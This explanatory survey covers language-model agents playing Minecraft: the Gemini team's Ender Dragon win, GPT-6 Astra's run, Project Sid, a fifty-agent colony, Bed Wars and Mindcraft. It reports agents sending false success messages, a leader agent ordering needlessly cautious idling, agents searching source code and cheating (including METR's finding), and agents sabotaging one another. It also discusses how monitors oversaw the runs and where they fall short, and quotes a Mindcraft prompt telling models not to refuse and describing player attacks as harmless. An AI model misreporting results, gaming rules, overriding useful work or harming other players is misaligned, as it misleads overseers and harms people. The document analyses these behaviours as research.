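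- **JARVIS-1** (November 2023) stores successful plans together with what was on the screen at the time, so that the model can look up a plan from a similar situation.
- **Optimus-1** (2024) divides its memory between a graph of how items depend on one another and a collection of past attempts, including failures.

The scores for DEPS and Ghost in the Minecraft don't show which had the better planner. DEPS relied on a trained network that worked from images and used a mouse and keyboard, and its researchers attribute much of the drop on harder tasks to this network. Ghost in the Minecraft used scripts that received data about the surrounding blocks directly.

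Ghost in the Minecraft provides separate evidence that storing past successes helps. Its agent saves the steps that worked, and a language model summarises them into a plan for next time. Without this memory, the agent's success rate at obtaining diamonds fell from 67.5% to 35.0%.

Nothing in these planners discouraged taking other people's property either. The DEPS paper lists taking beds from a village as one of the fastest ways to get a bed. Its network ranks subgoals by how soon the bot can finish them, so taking a nearby bed from somebody's house would rank highly.

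All of these systems depended on a lot of human preparation: people wrote the actions, collected the recipes or designed the prompts that kept the tasks in a sensible order. By 2026, stronger models could work with less preparation, and Faldor and colleagues' Gemini agents beat the game without a prepared curriculum.

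## Four Gemini agents defeat the Ender Dragon (2026)

In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that four language-model agents had killed the Ender Dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes of play. MineDojo had listed this among its "moonshot" goals in 2022, and in 2025 Jeff Clune, who had worked on VPT, described it to Scientific American as an even bigger target than the diamonds Dreamer had just found.

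The agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest models. They wrote 2,783 programs, exchanged 229 chat messages and died 605 times, or about once every eleven minutes per player. The median completion time for people on the website HowLongToBeat is 45 hours, although that figure isn't for teams of four. The fastest speedrunners need less than seven minutes in a random world.

### The set-up

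Each player was a separate copy of the same general-purpose coding agent. The researchers gave the agents Mineflayer and its pathfinder as published, with no extra game functions and nothing like Voyager's curriculum or ready-made starting skills. The agents played in a random world on Easy difficulty, with cheat commands disabled and no input from the researchers during the run.

The agents' objective, set out in one paragraph, was to defeat the dragon from a fresh start. They were permitted "any means of meeting it within the rules of survival mode" and could divide the work as they chose. Their other instructions, the same as for any environment, were to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, report honestly, and not exploit flaws in the environment or in how the researchers judged success.

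A day of play produces far more text than a language model can take in at once, so the harness condensed an agent's record when it grew too long. Each agent therefore had instructions to save to a lasting memory anything it would still need, such as unfinished work and next steps. Part of this memory was private, and the team shared the rest, which included coordinates, dangers and quirks of the tools.

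The four players made about 24,000 calls to the model. The estimated cost was $520 at Google's introductory list price and would be $1,040 at the standard price.

### How the run unfolded

Ten minutes in, the player janesick proposed a division of labour in the chat. Within a minute, auratian replied with a different plan, and the players soon settled into roles. While gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, bulicame went underground for diamonds, janesick made iron tools, and auratian prepared the portal to the Nether.

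| Time since the first program | What the team had done |
|---|---|
| 1 h 42 min | Lit a Nether portal in a village |
| About 5 h 30 min | Stored 15 Ender pearls in a shared chest |
| 10 h 46 min | Calculated where the stronghold was |
| 13 h 17 min | Opened the portal to the End |
| About 21 h | Worked out how to reach the dragon's crystals |
| 26 h 35 min | Destroyed the last crystal |
| 27 h 14 min | Killed the dragon |

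The team got its pearls by luring Endermen to shelters that three of the agents had built with ceilings two blocks high. Endermen teleport towards a player who looks at them, but they are nearly three blocks tall, so they couldn't get in.

Blaze powder was harder to get, and the team needed more than six hours to bring any back from the Nether. At one point janesick burned to death while carrying twelve pieces, and a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the fireball, auratian posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause and a fix.

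### Finding the stronghold from two throws

A thrown Eye of Ender flies toward the nearest stronghold but doesn't show how far away it is. To estimate the stronghold's location, a player can throw a second Eye from somewhere else, draw both directions as lines on a map, and see where they cross.

To do this, janesick wrote a program that threw an eye and recorded its position every 50 milliseconds. The program turned the positions into a line, which it combined with the line from an earlier throw:

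```
first starting point  + distance 1 × first direction
    = second starting point + distance 2 × second direction
```

The map has two horizontal coordinates, so this gives two equations for the two unknown distances. The first line started at (17.5, −164.5) and had the direction (0.324, −0.946), or 0.324 blocks east and 0.946 blocks north for each block along the line. The two lines crossed about 1,280 blocks along the first, at (432, −1376).

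The actual portal room was 43 metres from that point. This is a good result, because an error of one degree would move a line by about 22 metres at that distance. The agents could read blocks through solid rock, so a player standing at the crossing could probably have found the room with a block search.

### Recovering the twelve eyes

The team still had to carry the eyes 1.3 kilometres from the village to the stronghold. On the way, auratian drowned eight metres from bulicame while carrying all twelve.

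If nobody picked up the twelve eyes of ender within the usual five minutes, they would disappear, and the team would need twelve more pearls and twelve more pieces of blaze powder. The first supply had taken hours to collect. Both auratian and janesick sent bulicame the exact location of the eyes and the minute when they would disappear, and bulicame picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes left.

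The rescue also depended on bulicame reading the messages in time. Agents read chat only between programs, so a program lasting several minutes could have run past the deadline. Most of the team's programs were much shorter.

The agents had no instructions about rescues. The model had probably learned the five-minute limit from its training data, which included a lot about Minecraft, but the agents still had to apply it quickly.

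### Nearly fourteen hours in the End

The team spent about half the run fighting the dragon, which killed the players 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state and wrote rules for one another, such as never waiting on the platform where they arrived and approaching the dragon only while it was perched.

Sometimes the dragon got stuck. The game resets it if the End is empty long enough to unload, so the agents left by jumping into the void. This killed them and returned them to their beds, a shortcut that human players also use. Once, all four jumped within six minutes, so at least a few of the 605 deaths were deliberate.

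After about 21 hours, auratian worked out that the crystals on the pillars were undoing the team's damage to the dragon. Many human players know this before they first enter the End, and the model had probably read it many times. Even so, the team had been in the End for more than seven hours before auratian found a workable way to deal with the crystals:

1. Stand beside a pillar and stack dirt underfoot until level with the top.
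2. Punch the crystal to destroy it.
3. Dig back down through the dirt by hand.

This worked without a pickaxe, which helped players who kept dying and dropping their equipment, and dirt is easy to collect. The team destroyed all ten crystals in four hours and forty minutes, and gyldenia destroyed six of them. The dragon could no longer heal, and bulicame, down to 2.5 of 20 health points, killed it 39 minutes later.

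### False reports and leftover code

The agents sometimes told one another that they had succeeded when they hadn't. In one case, auratian's program sent a false success message. Auratian corrected it two minutes later, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch".

This can happen because a model writes the whole program, including any chat messages, before it runs. An invented example shows the problem:

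```
try to pick up the blaze powder
post in chat: "I have the blaze powder"
```

If the first line fails without stopping the program, the second still posts the message. A safer program would check the inventory first.

In another case, janesick burned to death and one second later reported coming back with twelve blaze powder. The timing suggests a similar mistake in the code. Within three minutes, gyldenia pointed out the contradiction.

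Both corrections came quickly, and the agents' instructions asked them to be honest. But the same kind of message could easily mislead people on a shared server. For example, a model might end a program with a message telling Anna that the bot has repaired her wall, and the bot would send it whether or not the repair worked.

Code could also keep running after the command-line tool had stopped waiting for it. An old program could keep a bot digging, for example, after the bot's model had moved on to another task. The agents wrote a counter that made such leftover code stop itself and used it in 1,519 programs, more than half the total.

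The counter was one of many tools the agents made. They kept 42 helper functions available between programs, including one that kept a bot afloat in water. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the team about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and all four agents later used a function that worked around it, in 655 programs altogether. The agents built this collection under a general instruction to make reusable tools, whereas Voyager's skill library was designed by its researchers.

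### What the agents could reach, and who was watching

Each program that ran in the game could control only its own character. It could load the standard modules of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, but it couldn't start other processes or write files. No program used a server command.

The agents themselves had much more access. Each had its own cloud machine with file editing, web search and a command line for running other software. These are normal tools for a coding agent, but the limits on the game programs were only one part of the containment, because an agent could have used its own machine to act outside the game.

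Faldor and colleagues checked for outside help after the run. None of the 2,839 programs from the whole session, which continued for a day after the win, made a network request or referred to a web source. No web source appears in the players' chat or the monitoring report either. The agents are therefore unlikely to have relied on a strategy guide, though an agent could have searched the web without mentioning it.

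Several things made the run easier to monitor:

- **The Observer** was a fifth copy of the same coding agent, and it never joined the game. It compared the players' claims with the records and published a live report. Its instructions asked it to report fabricated results and specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording or scoring of a task in a way its designers didn't intend.
- **A dashboard** let the researchers watch live and pause or stop the run. They never needed to.
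- **Full logs** covered every chat message and the server's record of deaths and achievements, as well as the programs. The win appears in the server log as bulicame earning "Free the End".
- **A manual review** let people check a sample of the logs for cheating.

The Observer's job was to report on the players, and it had little power to restrain them. It could intervene if a tool broke or the agents reached a usage limit, but it had instructions never to interfere with their strategy. It also ran on the same model as the players, so it might have missed the same things they did. The human review reduces this problem only for the part of the logs that people read.

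### What "no safety incidents" covers

The Observer and the manual reviews found no safety incidents in the run. This is good evidence that the agents didn't openly cheat or invent the win. The two false success reports evidently didn't count as incidents, which seems reasonable because the agents corrected them and they affected nobody outside the team.

The run is much weaker evidence about how the agents would behave around people, because there were none in the world. The team made its first base in a village, where it also found 55 blocks of lava for its portal and built the portal. It also left shelters and a bridge in the Nether. On a public server, people might have been living in the village, and some might have objected.

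The objective wouldn't have protected other players. It allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and those rules let players open other people's chests, take apart their houses and attack them. A server can have stricter rules, but someone would have to give them to the agents. The Observer would also need instructions to look for damage to other players' property, since stealing a bed doesn't necessarily involve fabricating a result or exploiting a flaw.

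### How much one run shows

This was the researchers' first launch, so they didn't pick a lucky success from a long series of failures. But we can't tell much from one success about how often the same set-up would work. Even if it succeeded only one time in five, a win on the first attempt wouldn't be especially surprising.

About 22% of the agents' programs, roughly 600, ended in an error, and the server restarted six times. The team was good at continuing after failures, which is useful in a task that lasts more than a day, but it was far from efficient.

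Some conditions made the task easier than it would be for a person at a screen. The agents could locate hidden blocks and read the dragon's current phase of behaviour as a number. They played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard and hunger can't kill a player. Their existing knowledge of the game also helped, so the result doesn't show that they could master an unfamiliar one.

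Hawking (2026) argues in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* that the achievement is more about completing a large coding task than fighting a dragon. That seems right, since the agents were often bad at staying alive but kept notes, fixed their tools and coordinated their work for more than a day. For a server owner, this means that an agent can now work on a project for much longer than anyone is likely to watch it.

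### A creeper ends GPT-6 Astra's run

In September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI streamed an attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to finish Minecraft. Astra built a partly automatic farm for killing blazes and collected six blaze rods. It then killed at least six Endermen and got three pearls.

Those six rods would make twelve pieces of powder, enough for all twelve Eyes of Ender, but three pearls would make only three eyes. Astra put its valuables in a chest. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, a creeper then blew up the chest and Astra's bed, so Astra lost its spawn point too.

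Astra discovered the loss later and spent several hours doing little except growing potatoes. Press reports called it defeated or depressed. PCGURU's *Ráeresztették a GPT-6 Astrát a Minecraftra* (2026) did too, but cautioned that the model hadn't actually become depressed. The farming could be an example of goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from its assigned goal as it takes more actions. It could also have begun as a sensible plan, because a player who has lost everything needs food, and then gone on too long.

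The notes Vals published suggest that Astra was working from the screen in real time. *Jeden Creeper wystarczył, by zatrzymać GPT-6 Astra* (Petryszyn, 2026) quotes an instruction in one of them not to waste another night chasing dark pink pixels, meaning pigs. Another note was a reminder that a tall green thing was sugar cane and not a creeper, and a third listed 15 seconds of thinking as one cause of a death. The Gemini agents could identify things much more easily because Mineflayer gave them the name of every creature nearby.

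Press accounts differ on how long the run lasted. Tom's Hardware and Petryszyn give 141 hours, Zazoom's *GPT-6 Astra gioca a Minecraft per 121 ore ma perde tutto* (2026) gives 121, and PCGURU gives 21. The most likely figure is 141 hours, because the earliest of these reports gives it and the other two figures could easily be copying errors. The run ended when the planned time was up, with Astra still stuck.

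This doesn't show that Gemini is the better player. The Gemini team also kept its pearls in a chest that a creeper could have destroyed. But each agent had three teammates to help replace whatever it lost, and it didn't have to recognise monsters from their colours.

### Two other dragon kills, and the claim to be first

Faldor and colleagues discuss two community projects that also reported killing the dragon that autumn. One of them, AI Bengineering, recorded a win on 15 September by a single Claude Opus 5 agent on Normal difficulty. The agent had 37 high-level Minecraft tools, so unlike the Gemini agents, it didn't have to write code for every action.

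The other project, by R. Malde, paired a planning model with a second model that selected actions. It used a fixed speedrun seed and Peaceful difficulty. A seed is a value that determines the world's terrain, so a developer who reuses one can know in advance where to go. Most monsters, including blazes, don't appear on Peaceful. A player therefore can't get blaze rods in the usual way and needs another way into the End, such as a portal frame that already contains all its eyes.

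On the same day as the Claude win, Vals wrote that Astra "had gotten further than any AI system had ever gone in Minecraft". That may have been true of the systems Vals knew about, but Astra never reached the End.

The Google DeepMind claim is narrower. Faldor and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents using only the standard Mineflayer library, without a world scouted in advance or other game-specific tools written by people. The Claude agent had such tools, and Malde's project used a known seed, so neither contradicts the full claim. Hawking's article repeats the claim under its headline without these conditions. If they are dropped, the Claude run has a strong case for being earlier, and it was on a harder difficulty.

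The Claude agent played alone with ready-made tools, while the Gemini agents worked as a team and wrote their own programs. It isn't obvious whether ready-made tools or teammates help more. Human speedrunners avoid such comparisons by keeping separate categories for fixed and random seeds, for Peaceful difficulty, and for teams of different sizes.

By late 2026, language-model agents could kill the dragon if they had suitable tools or could write code to control the game. Faldor and colleagues still consider playing from the screen with a mouse and keyboard much harder. Models are improving at other 3D games too. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that Astra completed the puzzle game without a walkthrough. Portal's levels are fixed, though, and players don't risk losing days of work to one enemy, as they do with Minecraft's creepers.

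## Many agents in one world: Project Sid (2024) and the fifty-agent colony (2026)

Researchers have also put much larger groups into one Minecraft world. In 2024 the AI startup Altera ran more than 1,000 language-model agents together to see whether they would form something like a society. In October 2026 the startup investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs, a company that builds environments for groups of agents, gave 50 agents three hours to build a civilization. In the first 90 seconds, the agents cut down almost every tree within reach of their starting point.

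### How Project Sid's agents worked

Altera called its experiments Project Sid. In *What is Project Sid?*, Altera describes its mission as building "digital humans", so the agents had to be able to talk while they worked.

A harness that waits for one model call to finish before starting the next is too slow for a world with many agents, because an agent planning a farm couldn't answer a neighbour or run from a zombie until it had finished. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes an architecture called PIANO, in which ten modules run at the same time and at different speeds. One module stores memories, and others set goals, talk, or keep track of how other agents seem to feel. Small neural networks handle quick reflexes, and a language model does the slower reasoning. All the modules read and write one shared record of the agent's state.

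Modules running in parallel can contradict one another. In the researchers' example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's talking module replies "Sure thing!", but another module sends Abby off to explore, and Bob tries to mine with a pickaxe that never arrived. Altera dealt with this by leaving all high-level decisions to one module, the Cognitive Controller:

1. The other modules add their latest information to the shared record.
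2. A filter passes part of the record to the controller. Altera's developers choose what gets through, so they can make an agent more sociable by always including information about other agents.
3. The controller makes one decision, such as giving Bob the pickaxe.
4. The controller sends this decision to the modules that talk and act.

Abby's words and actions are then more likely to match, though Abby could still promise a pickaxe that isn't in the inventory. A separate module compares the expected result of each action with the actual result.

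Altera first tested 25 agents that started too far apart to meet. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each agent collected an average of 17 different items in 30 minutes. Some collected fewer than five and the best collected 30 to 40, depending largely on where they started.

In a longer test, 49 agents together collected about 320 different items in four hours, roughly a third of those in the game. Altera's launch video, which Slashdot covered, promoted a figure of 32% as five times more than anyone had reported for an individual agent. But this compares a group's combined total with the total for one agent, such as Voyager. In the paper, Ahn and colleagues call a direct comparison with Voyager difficult.

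### Jobs, taxes and a parody religion

To study jobs, Altera put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes. They all had the same personality and the same goal, to survive and create an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, each agent received a summary of what the others were doing and either kept its current subgoal or chose a new one. GPT-4o later read these subgoals in sets of five and labelled each agent with a job, such as farmer, miner, guard or blacksmith.

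Most agents kept their roles, and the village ended up with a mixture of roles even though nobody had assigned them to particular agents. The researchers measured the variety with entropy, which is zero if every agent has the same role and highest if the agents are spread evenly across many roles. Without the modules that tracked other agents, the roles were less varied and didn't last. Information about their neighbours therefore seems to have helped the agents divide the work.

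But the prompts gave the agents a lot of help. Their memories already contained the coordinates of a farm, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, and each of these suggests a job. The prompts also told them to keep a subgoal until they achieved it, which would make roles last longer. Another instruction was "You CANNOT BUILD", probably because the agents had no vision and were bad at building.

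The tax experiment had 25 ordinary agents, three influencers and an election manager. Every two minutes, the ordinary agents received a signal to put 20% of their inventory into a community chest. After five of these collections, the rate could change:

1. The ordinary agents and the influencers gave their opinions of the law.
2. The election manager turned the opinions into amendments.
3. The ordinary agents voted.
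4. The manager rewrote the law, and five more collections followed.

The agents paid about 20% at first, as the law required. In one run with influencers who opposed the tax, the legal rate fell to 5–10% and the average payment fell to 9%. Influencers who favoured the tax pushed payments up. In a control version, Altera kept the law fixed regardless of the vote, and payments stayed the same. Altera ran each version four times, so this is fairly good evidence that the agents followed the written law and that a few persistent campaigners could get it changed.

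The new rate, however, came almost directly from a prompt. Altera had instructed an anti-tax influencer to believe that the rate "should be around 5-10%". The election manager also received the influencers' opinions, so this number could reach the ballot even if the influencers had persuaded nobody. The other agents still had to vote for it, but a tax of 20% every two minutes is heavy enough that an agent who gathered nothing would have only about a third of its belongings left after five collections.

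To study how ideas spread, Altera ran 500 agents for two and a half hours in an area with six towns. Twenty were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and their prompts made them determined to convert others. The number of converts was still rising after two hours.

The convert count is a poor measure of belief. An agent counted as a direct convert once it had used the word "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it had only mentioned pasta or spaghetti. An agent that told a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would count as a convert. The researchers also didn't allow agents to move back down the scale, so the total could never fall. The experiment does show that words given to 20 agents can spread through a large group by conversation alone.

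Other topics spread without priests to promote them. Agents in one town often discussed the environment, while pranks were a popular topic in another. A language model had generated the agents' personalities at random, and Altera hadn't assigned a topic to either town. With only one run, the difference could come from which personalities happened to start in each town.

| Experiment | What Altera supplied | What the agents worked out |
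|---|---|---|
| **Jobs** | The village goal, useful locations, a ban on building, and instructions to keep a subgoal until it was done | Which agent did which job |
| **Taxes** | The law, the voting system, the collection signal and the influencers' opinions | How to vote and how much to pay |
| **Religion** | The doctrine, 20 priests and their wish to convert others | Whom to talk to, and whether to repeat the words |
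| **Other topics** | Random personalities and the locations of six towns | Which topics became popular in each town |

OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* reports that the agents developed roles from "just a nudge", with no further human input. That is roughly accurate for the jobs, but not for the tax reform or the religion. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained on human writing can't show how a society would invent democracy or money from nothing.

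According to Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, Altera also had to add mechanisms to break the endless loops of polite agreement that some agents fell into.

The 1,000-agent figure in that headline comes from runs that Altera left out of its analysis. Those runs overloaded the Minecraft server, and agents stopped responding at times. On a server with human players, many bots could make the game unplayable even if the bots didn't damage anything.

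### Fifty agents and one goal

In the 2026 experiment, the researchers set up much less of the society in advance. According to Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), they put 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, into a survival world with one goal: "Build a thriving civilization." Each agent could write and run scripts built on Mineflayer, and had a directory of the group, a shared computer for files, and direct messages.

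The agents soon treated Ada as their leader, although nobody had appointed one. Ada was listed first in the directory, and the others began to message Ada for approval. Ada wrote a plan for the settlement and saved it on the shared computer, where everyone could read it. Being listed first is a weak reason to put an agent in charge, but it gave 50 identical agents an easy way to agree on a leader.

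On the first night, Rafe was mining coal when a zombie appeared. Rafe ran but didn't get away. Vera killed a zombie and a skeleton while lighting up a quarry, then made the skeleton's bone into bone meal, a fertilizer, and carried it to the farm, which monsters had overrun. A spider killed Vera there. By the twentieth minute, 22 agents had died. Only 12 more died in the remaining two hours and 40 minutes.

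Better shelters may explain some of the improvement, but the agents also gave up a lot of useful work. After the third night, Ada told the others to stop distant scouting and optional digging, and to "Idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks."

This was too cautious for Minecraft, where an agent that dies loses only the things it was carrying and comes back with its health and hunger restored. At one point the colony's most urgent case was Orla, who had 1.4 of 20 health points and was about 190 blocks from the main storage chest. The agents asked Rafe to help, but Orla would have lost only some equipment by dying and would have returned healthy and fed. The Gemini agents that beat the dragon died about 25 times as often per hour of play as the colony's agents.

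Food was the colony's main problem. Ada's early plan lists six wheat plants. Three wheat make one loaf of bread, so the first harvest would make two loaves for fifty agents, enough to fill half of one agent's hunger bar.

The agents responded by rationing food. Ines kept a list of who was hungry and approved withdrawals from the food chests. About an hour into the run, Ines allowed Lorcan to take one cooked cod and told Lorcan to eat it, confirm its effect on hunger and leave the other fish alone. Ada's rules also required Ines to check that an agent had received and eaten the food before marking the agent as served. This was a sensible precaution because language models sometimes report things they haven't done.

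Other rules look less sensible. 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments, describes four agents spending 11 minutes deciding who should apply bone meal to one wheat field. That was 44 of the run's 9,000 minutes of agent time. The headline of Tyson's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* (2026) attributes the failure to "paralyzing bureaucracy". The permits probably did slow the agents down, but with so little food near the start, the agents would have needed some way to share it. The order to stay in the shelters may have done more harm, because hungry agents who stay indoors can't plant more wheat.

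### How reasonable harvests strip an area

Cutting down a tree is the normal first step in Minecraft, but the 50 agents all did it at the same time and in the same place.

Suppose 50 bots each need ten logs, and a typical tree has five. Each bot cuts down only two trees, but together they remove 100. A moderator who checked any one bot's records would find few broken blocks and no sign of griefing. A limit of ten logs per bot wouldn't prevent this, since every bot stays within it.

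Copies of one model are likely to strip the nearest forest faster than people starting together on a new server, because the copies tend to choose the same first step and can all start within seconds. Altera's agents regularly received summaries of what their neighbours were doing. The agents in the 2026 colony could message each other, but they had little time in 90 seconds to discuss who should gather wood.

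Agents in Project Sid also concentrated too much on one material. When Altera had a language model summarise what the 500 agents were doing, its list included "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", an error pattern in which agents relied too heavily on particular resources.

Ada's plan addressed the shortage once the trees were gone. Under the plan, agents were to save and replant saplings, stop repeating one another's work, and explore farther away for wood, with a recommended forest about 175 blocks east of the main storage chest. They were also to protect immature wheat and keep breeding pairs of animals. These are good rules, but they would have been more useful at the start of the run, before the agents had cut down the nearest trees.

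No people lived near the colony. On a shared server, newcomers would find only stumps or bare ground where the forest had been, and the bots' owner might not know anything was wrong. The next bots to search for a log could do worse damage than the first because, with no trees left nearby, the closest log might be in the wall of somebody's house.

To prevent this, an owner would have to limit the group's total harvest and reserve some trees before the bots start. The agents could keep a shared count of the trees they cut, much as Ines later kept one list of food requests. This works only if agents check the count before they start cutting, since two of them could otherwise choose the same last tree.

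### More messages than a person can follow

The colony sent about 5,900 messages in three hours, or one every 1.8 seconds. The dragon team averaged one every seven minutes. A person spending five seconds on each of the colony's messages would need more than eight hours to read them all.

A supervisor would need to do more than read quickly, because the messages refer to one another. Ines's permission for Lorcan to take a fish makes sense only to someone who knows which fish the other agents have already claimed. The supervisor would also have to compare the messages with the shared files and the bots' actions in the game. Neighbours on a shared server might see even less, since direct messages don't appear in public chat.

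False statements can also spread through a group. Ahn and colleagues warn that an agent can store a claim another agent invented in conversation, and may then repeat it. If one bot reports that a house is abandoned, twenty others might start taking it apart, and each could cite a message as its reason. A supervisor would have to trace the claim back to the first bot and find out whether it had checked.

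Communication between agents doesn't necessarily improve their work. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) reports that agents did up to 15% worse on Minecraft tasks when they had to communicate detailed plans.

One response is to use more AI to sort through the output. Altera used language models to label its agents' jobs and summarise their goals. In an experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in software and review one another's findings, with a separate arbiter agent making the final decision. This leaves people with less to read, but they then depend on another model's summary or verdict. In Minecraft, a simpler check might catch more of the damage. A program could count the trees, crops and animals left in an area and alert a person when the number drops sharply, without needing to understand any of the messages.

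### GPT and Claude in Bed Wars

Y Combinator and Olam Labs also set ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bed Wars, a Minecraft team game. Each team has to protect its own bed while trying to destroy the other team's, because players return after dying only while their team's bed is intact.

According to 快科技, the GPT agents attacked more and used more complicated tactics, while the Claude agents mostly defended. At one point a fault in a tool stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents investigated and shared a workaround with their teammates. Some Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up.

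The GPT agents' response was clearly better for winning a match, because a team can't destroy a bed without breaking a block. On a shared server, it could be more dangerous. Digging fails both when a bot's tool is faulty and when the server's owner has protected the block. An agent that looks for another way to break the block, then tells nine others how to do it, could turn one attempt to get around a protected area into ten. The Claude agents that gave up would have left the protected area alone, though perhaps only because they had misunderstood the problem.

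The evidence about cheating is weaker. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a summary of a ZDNet article, reports that GPT agents searched for source code to gain an advantage, while Claude agents did not exploit the games' mechanics. It discusses Bed Wars together with Mindustry, another game in the experiments, so the searching may have happened in only one of them.

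This was cheating if the agents were searching the game's code for a way around its rules, but ordinary debugging if they were only reading the code of a broken tool. The evaluation organisation METR has found similar behaviour outside these games in a related OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Forkast reports that the model had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model with one of METR's harnesses, and that its methods included extracting hidden source code.

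In Mindustry, a factory-building and tower-defence game, 50 GPT agents beat 50 Claude agents by six matches to one. But if the teams were evenly matched, a win at least that lopsided by either side would happen about one time in eight.

### Does a model have a character?

According to 快科技, the researchers concluded that GPT agents work like a swarm of bees, with small tasks and constant messages, while Claude agents work as if under a single leader but reach agreement more democratically. This may describe the matches well, but it doesn't fit the fifty-agent colony well. The colony's agents also ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, but they put Ada in charge and asked permission to do small jobs.

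The colony also gives some reason to doubt that GPT is generally aggressive, because agents running on the same model that attacked in Bed Wars stayed indoors in the survival world. The goals probably explain much of the difference, since an agent has to attack to win Bed Wars, while an instruction to build a thriving civilization gives it reasons to keep everyone alive. Y Combinator didn't report a Claude colony in the same world, so nobody can tell whether Claude agents would have been bolder or cut down fewer trees.

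The fifty agents share a world, a leader, a food supply and a set of messages, so they aren't 50 separate tests. If Vera's death made several others more cautious, their caution isn't independent evidence about the model. For a claim about how GPT-6.1 Sol runs a colony, this is closer to one observation than to 50, although Tyson's headline uses the plural "50-agent teams" to describe what failed.

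A single run can still show what is possible. In the colony run, 50 agents cleared the nearby trees in 90 seconds, which is reason enough for a server owner to take the risk seriously. One run can't show how often this would happen or whether another model would do the same.

Claude's reputation for democracy also depends on the setting. The Shift's *Claude started a war and lost* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents sabotaged one another for four hours over a shared codebase.

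A fairer comparison would run each model several times in the same worlds, with the same tools and a different directory order each time. If whichever agent was listed first became the leader each time, the list order would explain Ada's leadership better than anything about Ada. 快科技 reports that the researchers want to try mixed teams and groups of different sizes. Y Combinator has since started a colony of 25 agents running on GPT-6.1 Terra. Because both the model and the number of agents changed, it will be hard to tell which caused any difference from the first colony.

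## Mindcraft: bots that take orders through chat, and the warning against public servers

Mindcraft is an open-source program that puts a language model into Minecraft as another player. People on the server type requests in the game's chat, and the bot tries to carry them out. The project started as a way to make bots for casual play, and researchers later used it to study teamwork. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot that broke windows in 2024 ran on Mindcraft.

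According to Mindcraft's *Documentation*, Kolby Nottingham and Max Robinson created the project. Like Voyager, it controls the character through Mineflayer. A Voyager bot picks its own tasks, but a Mindcraft bot usually gets them from whoever is talking to it, which could be anyone on a public server.

### A profile, a prompt and 47 commands

An owner sets up a bot with a profile, a short file that specifies its name, prompts and model. The profile can assign one model to conversation and others to writing code or interpreting images. The models can come from companies such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or run on the owner's computer.

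The main prompt printed in *Collaborating Action by Action* tells the model to be brief and act like a human player, and includes the instruction "don't refuse requests". It is also meant to keep the model from talking without acting. If someone asks the bot to stop, the model should include `!stop` in its reply, because the exclamation mark signals a command for Mindcraft to run. If the model only wrote "Sure, I've stopped", the bot would continue what it was doing.

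The 2025 version has 47 commands. Some, such as `!inventory` and `!nearbyBlocks`, fetch information. The model has to request this information because Mindcraft doesn't send a full description of the world each time. Others combine several actions. For example, `!givePlayer("randy", "oak_log", 4)` finds the player randy, walks over and drops four logs.

Some of these commands are risky on a shared server even when they work exactly as intended:

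- **`!collectBlocks`** gathers the nearest blocks of a given type, which may be part of a house.
- **`!takeFromChest`** takes items from the nearest chest, whoever owns it.
- **`!attackPlayer`** attacks a player until they die or run away. The description given to the model adds, "Remember this is just a game and does not cause real life harm." This was presumably meant to stop cautious models from refusing, but it would also make them less likely to refuse on a server where the victim hadn't agreed to fight.
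- **`!goal`** gives the bot a goal to work towards endlessly, so one chat message can affect what it does for hours.

Mindcraft also has the model summarise older conversation into a short memory. A hobbyist's notes from 2026, Hacks with Robots' *agentic minecraft*, include a memory prompt that limits the summary to 500 characters and asks for it in Chinese, probably because Chinese fits more meaning into the same number of characters. Even so, the summary has little room for promises to other players. If Anna asked the bot yesterday to leave her fence alone, the model may have dropped her request to make room for the location of an iron mine.

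### From a chat message to ten logs

Suppose Anna asks a bot called Andy for ten oak logs.

1. Mindcraft receives her message through Mineflayer and adds it to the conversation, with her name in front.
2. It fills in the prompt with Andy's memory, health and inventory, the list of commands, and some worked examples. It chooses examples whose embeddings are close to that of the current conversation.
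3. The model replies with something like `Sure! !collectBlocks("oak_log", 10)`.
4. Mindcraft recognises the command and runs the code for it. The code finds the nearest logs, walks to them and digs them out.
5. The code returns a line such as "Collected 10 oak_log", which goes into the conversation.
6. The model can now call `!givePlayer` to hand Anna the logs.

The results depend on the model. Hacks with Robots asked a bot running Ministral 3 8B, a small model, to collect 64 wood beside a tree farm. It piled up dirt to reach the treetops and broke the logs by hand without making an axe. The player had to keep prompting it to finish the job.

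If Anna asks for something no command covers, such as an unusual tower, the model can call `!newAction` with a description of the job. A model then writes a JavaScript program, using the conversation and a list of available functions, and revises the program if it fails, much as in Voyager. This works only if the owner has turned on code writing.

### MineCollab: teamwork in 2025

White, Nottingham and colleagues, who wrote *Collaborating Action by Action*, used Mindcraft to build a set of teamwork tests called MineCollab. They published the results in April 2025, using models from 2024. Each task needed at least two agents:

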